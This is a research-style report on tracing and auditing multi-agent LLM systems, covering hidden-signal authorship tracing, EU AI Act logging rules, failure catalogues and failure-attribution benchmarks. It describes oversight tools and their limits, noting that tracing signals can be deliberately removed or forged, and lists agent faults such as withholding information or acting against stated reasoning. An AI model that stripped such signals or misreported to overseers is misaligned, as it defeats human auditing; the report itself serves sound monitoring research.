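The program can catch a missing or invented identifier, but not a valid one attached to the wrong sentence. For example, the editor might write "You nearly had it" and mark the sentence T1, although the tutor agent never claimed that. Catching this error requires comparing the meaning of the sentence with the claim, as citation-checking agents do in research systems.

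The editor might also have produced "You nearly had it" by combining M1 and T1, even though neither agent proposed it. That makes the editor a source too, so it needs its own identifier for anything it adds.

Omissions are harder to trace because the output contains no sentence to mark. Suppose the tutor agent had also proposed asking how the learner got two fifths, and the orchestrator had dropped the question. A teacher could discover this only if the system had stored the rejected proposal and the decision to reject it.

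### Why deliberation blurs authorship

Even an unchanged winning proposal can have several sources if the agents discussed their drafts first. Under Qiu and Gill's revision rule, each agent may borrow one idea from the others before the final vote. A winning reply from the tutor agent could therefore include the motivational agent's best idea. A record that stored only the winner's name would show which agent worded the reply but could lead readers to credit that agent with another agent's idea.

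Comparing an agent's first and revised drafts shows what changed, but not always why. Suppose the tutor agent writes, "Your method is wrong and you have used it four times," the motivational agent calls this harsh, and the tutor agent deletes the second half. A search for shared phrases would miss the motivational agent's influence because it added no words to the reply.

Assigning credit is even harder when two critics make the same point. If the dialogue agent had also objected to the harsh sentence, either objection alone might have been enough to get it deleted. A developer who removed one objection and reran the revision could see the same deletion and wrongly conclude that the objection had had no effect. To detect this, the developer would also have to remove both.

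A practical record would keep every draft and criticism, along with each agent's own notes on which ideas it borrowed. It could then show every agent that had an opportunity to influence a sentence, but not always how much each one contributed.

### Recovering authorship from the text alone

Sometimes no record is available, for example because someone copied the reply into an email or the agents belong to different companies. *Auditable Agents* (2026) treats missing and detached logs as normal in deployed systems.

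Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, tested a way to record authorship in the text itself. A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each from possible tokens with different probabilities. In their method, Implicit Execution Tracing, each agent has a secret key that slightly raises the probabilities of some tokens and lowers those of others. The affected tokens depend on both the key and the preceding text, so readers should not notice a pattern.

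An auditor who holds all the keys can detect the pattern by giving each token a score under each key. The score of agent a for a stretch of w tokens starting at position t is the average

f(t, a) = (1/w) Σ xⱼ(a),

where xⱼ(a) measures how well token j fits agent a's key. The agent with the highest average is the likely writer. The method looks for shifts in that agent's lead over the runner-up, which suggest that another agent has taken over.

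Longer stretches of text identify the right key more reliably. Suppose a token's score averages 0.2 under the right key and 0 under a wrong one, with independent scores and a standard deviation of 1 under either key. The right key then scores higher than a given wrong key about 87% of the time over 64 tokens, but only about 71% of the time over 16.

The researchers tested the method on text from groups of four, five and six agents, all running on the small model Llama-3.1-8B. The agents communicated in a chain, a star or a tree, which made nine settings with 484 samples each. The table shows how often each method matched a token to the right agent.

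| Method | Tokens matched to the right agent |
|---|---|
| Asking GPT-5 mini or DeepSeek-V3.1 to work it out | 19–32% |
| Comparing the text with a statistical profile of each agent | 73–77% |
| Older hidden signals, with one key per agent | 74–84% |
| Implicit Execution Tracing | 82–87% |

The new method beat the best alternative by two to seven points, so most of its accuracy comes from using hidden signals at all. Its advantage was larger in recovering the order of the agents. But it still attributed roughly one token in seven to the wrong agent, which is a high error rate for identifying who wrote a single harmful sentence.

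Accuracy was highest with stretches of 64 tokens. The whole reply to the discouraged learner has only about 45 tokens, so one 64-token stretch would contain all three sentences. The method therefore suits long documents better than short tutoring messages.

Replacing names and email addresses with placeholders had little effect on accuracy, but rewriting the text reduced it more. Translating the text into French and back lowered accuracy by at most 2.4 points, while translating it into Chinese and back lowered it by more than five. Replacing a tenth of the segments with unmarked text lowered it by 5.6 points. These tests used the true boundaries between agents, so the results may be worse when the method has to find the boundaries too.

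An editor agent that rewrites everything would replace the other agents' signals with its own. Because the method identifies which agent worded the text, it could correctly name the editor but could not show that the false reassurance came from the motivational agent.

Nian and colleagues also removed the agents' names from transcripts of failed runs and tested whether three existing search methods could find the agent responsible. The methods found it in 0% to 4% of cases without the names, 22% to 24% when hidden signals had restored the identities, and 35% to 54% with the names intact. The near-zero results are partly due to the test's design, because the search methods had no name to choose when the transcript called every agent "Agent".

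The signals did not significantly change the model's accuracy on two sets of 100 mathematics problems, although tests of that size could miss a drop of a few points. The method works only if every agent cooperates and the developer can access the token probabilities during generation, which companies that sell access to models do not always provide. It does not protect against someone who deliberately removes or forges a signal.

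### An agent's stated reason

A record may also contain the agents' explanations. If the motivational agent is prompted to explain why it proposed delaying the correction, it might answer that the learner sounded discouraged. The explanation is useful, but it is newly generated text rather than a readout of the computation that produced the proposal. If the system requests the explanation in a new call, the model may not receive all the input it had when it made the proposal.

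An agent's explanation can also omit causes that the agent cannot observe. In Xu and colleagues' debates, for example, the stronger agent won more disputes when it spoke first. An agent that gave way could explain which points in the other's argument persuaded it, but it was exposed to only one of the two speaking orders, so it could not detect that the order had mattered.

Developers can test a stated reason by changing the circumstances it refers to and rerunning the step repeatedly, since the output can vary by chance. Suppose the motivational agent proposes a delay in 18 of 20 runs, and the developer then removes "fractions are hopeless" from the learner's message. If the agent still proposes a delay in 17 of 20 runs, the learner's discouragement probably made little difference. If the number falls to four, it probably mattered.

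Rules in ordinary code are easier to verify. If a program always puts the tutor agent's proposal first, the recorded rule fully explains the order, and anyone can check it by running the program on the stored proposals. In the example record, however, the orchestrator is a language model that was instructed to "reassure first, then correct", and the record does not prove that this instruction determined its choice.

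### When the law requires logs

The European Union's AI Act requires logs only for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explain which educational systems belong in that class. Four uses count:

- deciding who gets into a school or course
- evaluating what people have learned
- assessing what level of education someone should receive
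- watching for cheating during tests

Under the draft, a tutor that only gives feedback and supports learning is not high-risk, but it becomes high-risk if its output counts towards grades. In one of the European Commission's examples, a learning assistant gives students feedback and writes a report at the end of each unit. The assistant is high-risk because the teacher also uses the reports to decide grades.

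The fractions tutor could therefore move into the high-risk class even if its software stays the same. It is probably outside that class if it uses an estimate of the learner's mastery to choose the next exercise, but it is inside once the school starts using the same estimate for final grades. The boundary is less clear when a tutor recommends what to study next. The draft excludes systems that adjust the difficulty of course materials, but includes those a school uses to decide whether a student moves to a higher-level course.

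Using separate agents for teaching and grading may not avoid the rules. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft also covers linked agentic systems whose coordinated actions serve a high-risk purpose. The Act makes exceptions for minor tasks, such as averaging marks teachers have already given, but not for systems that profile people.

The Act also bans systems that infer emotions in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons, which could affect motivational agents. It defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions from biometric data, such as a voice or facial expression. An agent that listens for frustration in a learner's voice could therefore be illegal, but one that reads only the typed words "fractions are hopeless" seems to fall outside the definition.

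According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk systems must be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The full text, on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page, requires the logs to cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to monitoring the system after it goes on the market, and to the monitoring of its operation by the organisations that use it.

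Article 12 specifies minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems. For a high-risk tutoring system, the level of traceability must be "appropriate to the intended purpose". The article does not expressly require a log to identify which agent produced each sentence or which rule settled a conflict.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions are not enough for high-risk work shared between people and AI. Such logs do not capture unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight, which it says cause many serious failures. This is an interpretation of Article 12, but it fits the example. A log of the learner's message and the final reply would contain the false reassurance without showing how a narrow handoff had produced it.

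These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, citing delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. The National Law Review reports that the start date for high-risk systems in education and the other listed areas moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products with their own EU safety rules, the start date is 2 August 2028.

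The draft guidelines could also still change. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance company, consultation closed on 23 July 2026, and the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. Authorities will probably start from the guidelines when deciding whether a particular tutor needs logs, although the guidelines are not law.

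## Failed runs: kinds of failure and the search for the responsible agent

A stored trace is most useful after a run has failed, because a developer can then search it for the step to fix. Some researchers read many failed runs and sort the faults into kinds. Others take one failed run at a time and try to identify the agent and the step responsible, a task known as failure attribution. Nearly all the runs they study come from programming, mathematics and web research, where researchers can use a test or an answer key to tell that a result is wrong.

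### Fourteen kinds of failure

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents MAST, a widely cited catalogue of faults. Six experts read 150 traces from five systems, including ChatDev and MetaGPT, without a list of faults to look for. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines, and each expert spent over 20 hours on them. The experts noted every fault, grouped similar ones, and stopped when further traces yielded no new kinds. The resulting catalogue has 14 kinds of fault in three groups.

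Three of the experts then tested the definitions by labelling five traces independently, discussing their disagreements and revising the definitions. They repeated this process twice with new traces. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.88 in the final rounds. That is high, but the experts labelled only a handful of traces and had just settled the definitions together. On two systems not used to develop the catalogue, human labellers reached a kappa of 0.79.

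The published dataset has 1,642 traces from seven frameworks. An LLM judge, OpenAI's o1, labelled all of them, and people also labelled 210. In a test against experts, o1 found 77% of the faults the experts had marked, and the experts had marked 83% of the faults o1 reported.

Faults of system design, such as repeating finished steps or not recognising when to stop, make up 44% of all the faults found. Misalignment between agents accounts for 32%, and poor checking or stopping too early for 24%. The published percentages for the 14 kinds add up to 100, so they are shares of faults, not of runs. A kind with a 2% share could occur in far more than 2% of runs.

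Seven of the 14 kinds concern roles and coordination. The examples in the table are invented and use the fractions lesson.

| Kind of fault | Share of all faults | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the assigned role | 1.5% | The motivational agent starts teaching common denominators. |
| Restarting the conversation | 2.2% | Halfway through, the tutor agent greets the learner and sets the first sum again. |
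| Not asking for clarification | 6.8% | The orchestrator requests "the next exercise", and the exercise agent guesses the topic. |
| Drifting from the task | 7.4% | The agents discuss the history of fractions while the learner waits for help. |
| Withholding information | 0.9% | The diagnostic agent has seen the same mistake three times but reports only "slip". |
| Ignoring another agent | 1.9% | The motivational agent warns that the learner wants no more hints, and the tutor agent sends one. |
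| Acting against its own reasoning | 13.2% | The tutor agent reasons that it should hold back the answer, then writes "five sixths". |

In ChatDev, the agent playing the chief product officer sometimes ended a discussion before the chief executive agent had agreed. In another system, a phone agent had the required username format but did not pass it to the supervisor agent. The supervisor did not request it, and the logins kept failing.

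The most common fault in the misalignment group, an agent acting against its own reasoning, can occur with only one agent. Without it, the group would fall from 32% of all faults to 19%. The two kinds closest to a conflict between specialists, leaving a role and ignoring another agent, together make up 3.4% of all faults. A single assistant could also make most of the faults found in these systems.

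Faults that have different causes and need different repairs can also look the same in a trace. If the tutor agent doesn't account for the learner's earlier mistakes, the diagnostic agent may not have passed them on, the tutor agent may have received them but not used them, or the system may have cut them from the context.

### What the attempted fixes achieved

Cemri and colleagues tried two fixes on ChatDev, using GPT-4o and 32 small programming tasks, such as writing a chess game. The first changed the role prompts to let only the senior agent end a discussion and to tell the reviewer to look for unusual cases. The second changed the workflow to send the program back for revision until the chief technology officer agent confirmed that the team had dealt with every review, or until it reached a maximum number of rounds.

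The success rate on the 32 tasks rose from 25% (8 working programs) to 34% (11) with the new prompts and to 41% (13) with the new order. On HumanEval, a standard set of short coding problems, the score rose from 89.6% to 90.3% with the new prompts and to 91.5% with the new order. Most of the larger programs still failed after either fix.

A second case study, more relevant to specialised agents, used 200 school mathematics problems and a pair of agents, one playing a student and the other an assistant that could run code. One fix gave the pair a clearer prompt with a section on checking the answer. The other replaced the pair with a problem solver, a coder and a verifier, and only the verifier could end the discussion. The scores are averages of six repetitions.

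| Version | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original pair | 84.8% | 84.3% |
| Clearer prompt with checking | 89.8% | 89.0% |
| Solver, coder and verifier | 85.5% | 88.8% |

Using three specialised agents worked no better than improving the prompt, and with GPT-4 their gain over the original two agents was not statistically significant (p = 0.4).

Cemri and colleagues argue that better models alone will not remove these faults, because many come from how the system organises its agents. The fixes partly support this, since they raised scores without changing the model. But the study's data also show that the model has a strong effect. In 100 ChatDev runs with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, agents left their roles in 4 runs and ignored another agent in 2. With CodeLlama-7B, a smaller and older model, the counts were 45 and 42.

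The newest model in the study was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, and the others included GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The 14 kinds of failure are still useful terms for describing a failed run, but their shares in the study are a poor guide to how often each one occurs in pipelines that use late-2026 models.

A list of faults also doesn't show which one caused the failure, and a developer needs to know that to decide what to repair. Successful runs contained faults too, especially careless checking.

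### Two definitions of the responsible step

Let τ be a run with numbered steps, and let Z(τ) be 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. The responsible agent is the one that acted at the responsible step, and two definitions of that step are in use.

The first is the **earliest decisive error**. Write τ⁽ᵗ⁾ for the run as it would have gone if the agent at step t had acted correctly and everything afterwards had unfolded from there. The responsible step is

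t* = min { t : Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0 },

the earliest step whose correction would have saved the run. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, use this definition, as do most papers on the subject.

The second is the **earliest point of no return**. Here the responsible step is

t* = min { t : Z(τ′) = 1 for every possible run τ′ that shares steps 1 to t with τ },

the earliest step after which every continuation fails. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, adopt this one.

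The definitions can give different answers when a pipeline has a checker. Suppose the orchestrator passes on the learner's message at step 1, and the tutor agent wrongly accepts 2/5 as the sum of 1/2 and 1/3 at step 2. The motivational agent adds praise at step 3, a checking agent approves the reply at step 4, and the system sends it at step 5.

Correcting either step 2 or step 4 would have saved the run. Under the first definition, the tutor agent is responsible because step 2 comes first. Under the second, the checker is responsible because it could still have rejected the reply after step 2, and the run was lost only when it approved the reply. Barrak's blame rule for runs with known answers would also make the tutor agent responsible here.

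A developer who uses the first definition will repair the tutor agent's prompt, while one who uses the second will repair the checker's. If tutor agents will always make some mistakes, improving the checker may be more worthwhile, but a checker that has to catch many mistakes will miss more of them.

Another problem with the second definition is that, taken literally, it would put the point of no return near the end of almost every run. A language model's output varies, so there is nearly always some possible continuation in which a later agent detects the error. Chen and colleagues avoid this by asking which agent's job it was to catch the error. Responsibility then depends on the role prompts as well as on events. If a developer adds "check the mathematics" to the motivational agent's instructions and that agent's behaviour stays the same, it can become responsible for errors previously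 attributed to the tutor agent.

### Who&When and the first attempts

Who&When, released in 2025 by Shaokun Zhang and colleagues, was the first benchmark for failure attribution. It has 184 failed runs on questions that require searching the web, reading files or calculating. Experts applied the first definition and discussed each run until they agreed on the responsible agent and step.

The benchmark has two parts, named for how the agent teams were built. The 58 "hand-crafted" runs come from Magentic-One, a fixed team of agents that people designed. The 126 "algorithm-generated" runs come from CaptainAgent, a program that assembles a new team for each task. According to Chen and colleagues, the hand-crafted runs average about 29 model calls and the algorithm-generated runs about 10, so the responsible step is harder to find in the hand-crafted runs.

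The benchmark's creators tried three ways of questioning a language model about a failed run:

- **All at once:** the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step:** the model reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it judges to be the error.
- **Binary search:** the model says which half of the log contains the error, then which half of that half, until one step remains.

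Binary search needs only six questions for a log of 64 steps, but it cannot recover from a wrong answer. If the model picks the correct half 85% of the time, it finds the correct step about 38% of the time (0.85⁶). Step-by-step reading has a similar weakness, because one false alarm ends the search.

Chen and colleagues report that in the original tests, reading the whole log at once identified the responsible agent in 51% to 54% of runs and the step in only 12.5% to 13.5%. These poor early results led researchers to build more elaborate methods, and are now mainly of historical interest.

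### The best scores of 2026

Scores on Who&When are comparable only if the methods had the same information. Some tests give the method the correct answer to the original question, which makes the error much easier to spot. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 methods that were not given this answer. The table shows the percentage of runs in which some of these methods named the right agent or step. CHIEF is Wang and colleagues' method, EMFA is Liao and colleagues' method, and AgenTracer is a language model trained for this task.

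| Method | Hand-crafted: agent | Hand-crafted: step | Generated: agent | Generated: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
| All at once | 48.3 | 5.2 | 59.5 | 15.9 |
| Step by step | 34.3 | 6.9 | 28.3 | 17.8 |
| Binary search | 36.2 | 6.9 | 30.1 | 16.6 |
| AgenTracer | 63.8 | 20.7 | 63.7 | 37.3 |
| CHIEF | 72.4 | 29.3 | **68.8** | 45.6 |
| EMFA | **74.1** | **32.8** | 66.7 | **50.0** |

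The four methods left out of the table scored below the best method in every column. On the shorter, generated runs, all three original ways of questioning a model found the step less often than random choice did.

EMFA has the best step scores in both parts, but its lead is small. On the hand-crafted runs, it found the right step in 19 of 58 and CHIEF in 17. EMFA also ran on GPT-4o, while CHIEF ran on DeepSeek-V3.2. When Liao and colleagues ran EMFA on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, its step scores fell to 24.6% and 40.5%, below CHIEF's. The ranking may therefore depend on the language model as much as on the method.

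Given the task's correct answer, CHIEF identified the right agent in about 77% of runs in each part and the right step in 52% of the generated runs. On the hand-crafted runs, FAMAS, a method that reruns the failed task many times, had the best step score with the answer available, at 41%.

Newer language models do much better even without a special method. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) prompted several of them directly. On generated runs, GPT-5.6 Terra found the step in 52% and Claude Opus 5 found the agent in 67%. On hand-crafted runs, Claude Opus 4.8 found the step in 39% and Opus 5 found the agent in 82%. These scores are not comparable with those in the table above, because the percentages are consistent with samples of 63 and 28 runs, about half of the benchmark. Testing current models with and without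 an elaborate method on the same runs could show how much the method still adds.

### Building a graph from the log

A log lists steps in the order in which they happened, but an error at step 16 may come from something an agent wrote at step 3. CHIEF therefore turns the log into a graph of what depends on what. A language model does this in stages:

1. It divides the run into subtasks, using two solved examples of similar tasks as a guide, and checks that the division matches the log.
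2. For each agent in each subtask, it extracts what the agent observed, thought, did and obtained.
3. It links subtasks, agents and steps wherever one used the output of another.

Next, the model writes a standard for each subtask, listing the subtask's goal, preconditions, relevant evidence and criteria for success. It then works backwards from the end to identify the subtasks that fell short of their standard, then the agents that went wrong in those subtasks, and finally the steps where they went wrong.

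This leaves several suspect steps, most of which may only have passed on an earlier mistake. If a suspect step received correct inputs but produced a wrong output, CHIEF holds it responsible. If its inputs were already wrong, CHIEF traces the data back to the step where the error first appeared. When agents repeat themselves, the planner is responsible if it kept giving the same failed instruction, and the agent carrying out the plan is responsible if it kept failing at sensible new ones. CHIEF drops any error that a later step corrected.

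In the fractions lesson from the previous section, CHIEF would trace the claim "this was only a slip" back to the diagnostic agent. That agent received the learner's real message and produced a wrong label, so the search would end there.

The graph is of little use without the later stages. On the hand-crafted runs, with the correct answer available, giving a model the graph alone raised its step score from 5% to 19% but lowered its agent score from 50% to 38%. The full method reached 29% for steps and 78% for agents. Wang and colleagues suggest that a dense graph overwhelms a model that has no guidance on how to search it. They also warn that if the model invents a link while building the graph, the error can carry through to the verdict.

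CHIEF used about 55,000 tokens per hand-crafted run, compared with 22,000 for reading the log all at once and 432,000 for FAMAS.

### Following an error forwards

EMFA also builds a graph, but it reconstructs how the error spread before it chooses any suspects. It first finds the step where the failure became visible, such as the one that produced a wrong final answer. It then works backwards to collect every earlier step whose information fed into that result. Finally, it goes through those steps in their original order and marks where a mistake entered, passed between agents, changed form or was corrected.

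Some runs fail without any mistake spreading. For example, one agent may keep searching for a page that doesn't exist while another keeps asking for it. EMFA looks for such loops separately and tries to find the step that started or sustained them. This search and the one for spreading mistakes each supply up to two candidates, and a language model judges which one, if corrected, would have made the run succeed.

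The step score on the generated runs fell from 50% to 33% without the search for loops, and to 13% without the search for spreading mistakes.

EMFA also contains rules for recurring borderline cases, such as whether whoever wrote a plan or the agent that followed it is responsible. A development team that decides these cases differently would need to change the rules.

### Small models that score each step

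CHIEF and EMFA make many calls to a large model, whereas *StepFinder* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a much smaller network that generates no text. An embedding model first turns the content of each step, and the name of the agent that took it, into lists of numbers. A recurrent network then processes the sequence in both directions, so the numbers for each step reflect what came before and after. An attention layer compares every pair of steps and gives extra weight to pairs from similar agents.

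The final score of step t in a run of T steps is

score(t) = ℓ(t) + βΔ(t) − γ(t − 1)/(T − 1).

Here ℓ(t) is the network's estimate that step t is the error, and Δ(t) measures how abruptly the run changes around that step. The last term penalises later steps, rising from zero at the first step to γ at the last. The method selects the step with the highest score as the error.

Zhu and colleagues trained StepFinder's network on 4,168 failed runs, many of which a language model had written to contain a known error. StepFinder found the faulty step in 29.6% of generated runs and 23.0% of hand-crafted ones. Its accuracy was well below that of CHIEF and EMFA, but it took 0.6 seconds per generated run, compared with 2.9 seconds for GPT-4o reading the whole log at once. On the longer hand-crafted runs, StepFinder and GPT-4o took almost the same time.

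A ranking can be more useful than a single answer. StepFinder placed the right step in its top three in 60% of generated runs and 30% of hand-crafted ones. A developer who reads those three steps instead of the whole log would therefore often find the error in a short run, but usually not in a long one.

AgenTracer uses a language model with 8 billion parameters. According to *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026), AgenTracer's developers obtained labelled runs by replaying failed runs with corrections to see which correction mattered, and by inserting faults at chosen steps in other runs. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning to name both the agent and the step responsible for the failure. This method produces many labels without asking experts to read every log, but an inserted fault may be easier to recognise than one that arises naturally.

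ASCon is another small trained model. For each step, it processes the earlier and later steps separately, because the earlier ones help show whether the step was wrong and the later ones show what damage it did. It also combines each agent's steps into a profile, which it uses to reassess the individual steps.

Jiang and colleagues measured a clear drawback of training by testing models on runs from outside the models' training data. The first two columns below come from 790 test runs in an extended version of AgenTracer's dataset, and the last two come from Who&When. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was not trained for the task.

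| Model | Familiar data: agent | Familiar data: step | Who&When: agent | Who&When: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StepFinder | 75% | 53% | 43% | 19% |
| ASCon | 81% | 63% | 46% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54% | 33% | 59% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro with ASCon's scores | – | – | 67% | 43% |

On unfamiliar runs, the small models lost most of their advantage. They found the faulty step in 19% and 20% of Who&When runs, only slightly better than the 14% or so expected from random choice. Yet adding ASCon's scores to the large model's prompt nearly doubled the large model's step score. The small model seems to narrow the search, and the large one can then judge what the remaining steps mean.

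Zheng and colleagues found that even in small models not trained for this task, the internal activations contain more information about the error than the answers do. They trained a linear classifier to find the responsible step from the activations of Qwen 2.5 7B as it processed a log. The classifier identified the correct step in 48% of generated runs, compared with 14% for the best way of prompting the same model. They trained it on other runs from the same benchmark, so it may partly have learned what errors in that benchmark look like and could score lower on a different system.

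### What a full trace adds

Who&When records the agents' outputs but not all of their inputs. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of its runs, a developer could not reliably identify the responsible step from the outputs alone. They therefore built TraceElephant, a set of 220 failed runs that also includes each step's input, the agents' prompts and tools, and the system's code. The runs come from CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and SWE-Agent, a single-agent programming system that they treat as a set of separate components.

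They then removed parts of the record to see how much each part contributed. The attribution method was a GPT-4o agent that could look up individual steps and had access to the correct answer or test results.

| Information available | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| Without prompts, tools and system design | 57% | 23% |
| Without the inputs to each step | 56% | 19% |
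| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

The 76% improvement for steps reported in the abstract is the relative gain from 17% to 30%, a rise of 13 percentage points. Inputs contributed more than the description of the system. In the fractions lesson, for example, the narrow handoff behind the wrong diagnosis is visible only in the diagnostic agent's input.

Even with a full trace, the method identified the wrong step in seven runs out of ten. It did worst on errors in the early part of Magentic-One's runs, getting 8% right, compared with 52% in the last third. A bad plan may cause no visible trouble until much later, whereas a late mistake often occurs close to the failure it causes.

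Who&When uses the first definition of responsibility and TraceElephant uses the second, so a method's score on one is weak evidence of how it would do on the other.

### Disputed labels and a preference for early steps

All these scores measure how often a method agrees with experts, who often disagree with each other. When Chen and colleagues' three annotators first labelled runs independently, Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. They then discussed their differences until they agreed on every label, so the scores count a method as wrong even if it gives an answer that one annotator first chose and later dropped.

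Wang and colleagues describe a run that shows how such disputes arise. The task required a place within a five-minute walk. The orchestrator noted the requirement at step 14, the web-searching agent overlooked it at step 16, and the failure became apparent at step 19. One reader might blame the web-searching agent for ignoring a stated requirement, while another might blame the orchestrator for not including it clearly enough in the instruction.

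The position of errors in a benchmark's runs also affects the scores. In TraceElephant, the responsible steps cluster near the start of Magentic-One and SWE-Agent runs but are spread throughout CaptainAgent runs. StepFinder penalises late steps and so favours early ones, and removing the penalty lowered accuracy by about three points in both parts of Who&When. Zhu and colleagues also chose a different penalty for each part, 0.4 for generated runs and 0.75 for hand-crafted ones. In a pipeline that ends with a checker, the same preference for early steps would count against selecting the checker, even when it is the agent that needs repair.

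### More than one culprit

Both definitions assume one responsible step, but several agents can contribute to a failure. Suppose the tutor agent explains the wrong method and the editor separately miscopies the learner's sum. Correcting either error alone would leave the other and wouldn't save the run, so the first definition identifies no responsible agent. Under the second, the tutor agent is responsible, provided no later agent had the job of catching its mistake, and the editor's error is left out.

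Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested CHIEF on failures that build up from several small errors. Jiang and colleagues tested ASCon on Aegis-Bench, a collection in which a run can have several faulty agents, each with its own kind of fault. ASCon identified faulty agents well, with an F1 score of 86 out of 100. Its score fell to 32 when it also had to match each agent with the right kind of fault, but the best competing method scored only 18.

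A graded measure would suit shared responsibility better. The method sketched here is this report's own, not a published one. Suppose that a run succeeds 90% of the time from the start, 60% of the time once the tutor agent has made its error, and 5% of the time once the checker has approved that error. The tutor agent's step then lowers the chance of success by 30 percentage points, and the checker's lowers it by 55. Both agents appear in the result, so a developer can see that repairing either would help.

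Such a measure needs many replays. Estimating a 60% success rate to within ten percentage points takes about 92 replays for each step of interest.

### Corrections that nobody replayed

The first definition depends on what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. Correcting the step and running the rest again would test this directly, but few studies do so. CHIEF and EMFA both use a language model to judge from the log whether a correction would have helped. Liao and colleagues note that this matches how Who&When was labelled, which relied on expert judgement. A method can therefore score well by reproducing the experts' reasoning, even where a replay would show that both are wrong.

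FAMAS reruns the task and looks for steps that tend to appear when runs fail. These steps are correlated with failure, but they may be symptoms of it rather than causes.

Chen and colleagues came closer to a direct test. Their method identified up to three suspected errors, replayed the run to each one, changed the input to steer the agent away from it, and checked the next three steps. This raised the step score from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about seven more runs out of 220. They stopped after three steps because random variation builds up in longer replays, and because many runs failed for other reasons even after a good correction. The replays therefore show whether the agents' behaviour improved over those three steps, not whether the run would have succeeded.

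Developers can test a repair more directly by making the change and measuring the success rate over many new runs, as Cemri and colleagues did with ChatDev. This shows whether the repair works, but it doesn't prove which agent was responsible for an earlier failure.

Replay is even harder in tutoring. A developer can rerun the agents from the step where the diagnostic agent wrote "slip" and compare the new replies with the old one, but cannot repeat the session with the learner who read the original reply and gave up as if it had never happened. The developer would have to try the repaired system with other learners.

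## Reports from systems in use

New people use a deployed system every day, so its developers can see whether a fix helps later users. Their reports cover real workloads, waiting times and complaints. But developers rarely run an old and a new design side by side, they choose which projects to write about, and many sell the models or tools they describe. Their reports are therefore better evidence that a problem occurs than of what caused it.

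### A student-support system that went back to one agent

WGU Labs, an affiliate of the online Western Governors University, built an assistant for a student body of more than 180,000. Its first design, from late 2024, had five specialist agents covering mental health, academic support, financial aid, careers and general knowledge. An orchestrator sent each question to a specialist. A "Compassionate Coach" agent used research on belonging and student success to refine every answer before the student saw it.

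In user tests, replies took 38 seconds on average and often more than 60. Some agents lost track of the topic or restarted the conversation, because each specialist treated its turn as the beginning of a new session. Answers often ran to three or four paragraphs with two or three questions at the end, even after the developers told the agents to be brief. The developers removed the general-knowledge agent because it received many questions that the other specialists could have handled.

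By early summer 2025, newer models could process much more text at once. WGU Labs put all the specialist knowledge and the coaching instructions into a single agent, which could still search the specialist knowledge bases. Response times fell to under 4.9 seconds, and WGU Labs reports that quality, empathy and depth did not decline, though it gives no scores for either version.

The models changed at the same time as the design, so the comparison can't show how much each change shortened the wait. A rough calculation suggests that both mattered. If each reply in the old system needed three calls of equal length (orchestrator, specialist and coach), each call took about 13 seconds. Removing two of them would have cut the wait from 38 seconds to 13, so the rest of the reduction must have come from something else, such as a faster model or shorter answers. The developers could have separated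 the causes by running the old pipeline on the new models.

The restarted conversations are also weak evidence against using several agents. A specialist that treats an ongoing session as new probably did not receive the earlier messages, or received them in a form it did not use. A better handoff might have fixed this without merging the agents, but it would not have made the replies faster.

About 600 students were invited to test the coach, 180 used it actively and 160 answered a survey. Of the respondents, 56% found it "very helpful" and 75% named specific problems, including garbled text, wrong names and what looked like leaked system prompts. Some students reported information about exam fees as an error, but it was correct. The survey cannot show whether students preferred one agent to several, because WGU Labs does not say which version they used. It still uses several agents to improve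 the system outside live chats, when no one is waiting for a reply.

### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes the pipeline behind the Research feature of its Claude assistant. A lead agent plans the work and saves the plan so that it isn't lost if the system cuts off text beyond 200,000 tokens. It then creates subagents, which search different parts of the question in parallel and return their findings. The lead agent combines these findings and decides whether to create more subagents. Finally, a separate citation agent searches the documents for the source of each claim in the report.

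The citation agent links claims to documents, but a developer still needs the trace to learn which subagent found a document or why the lead agent relied on it.

A system with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's own research test. In the company's example, the agents were asked to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The system divided up the companies, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed. The size of the overall gain is hard to judge without the underlying scores, because a rise from 20% to 38% and one from 50% to 95% would both be gains of about 90%.

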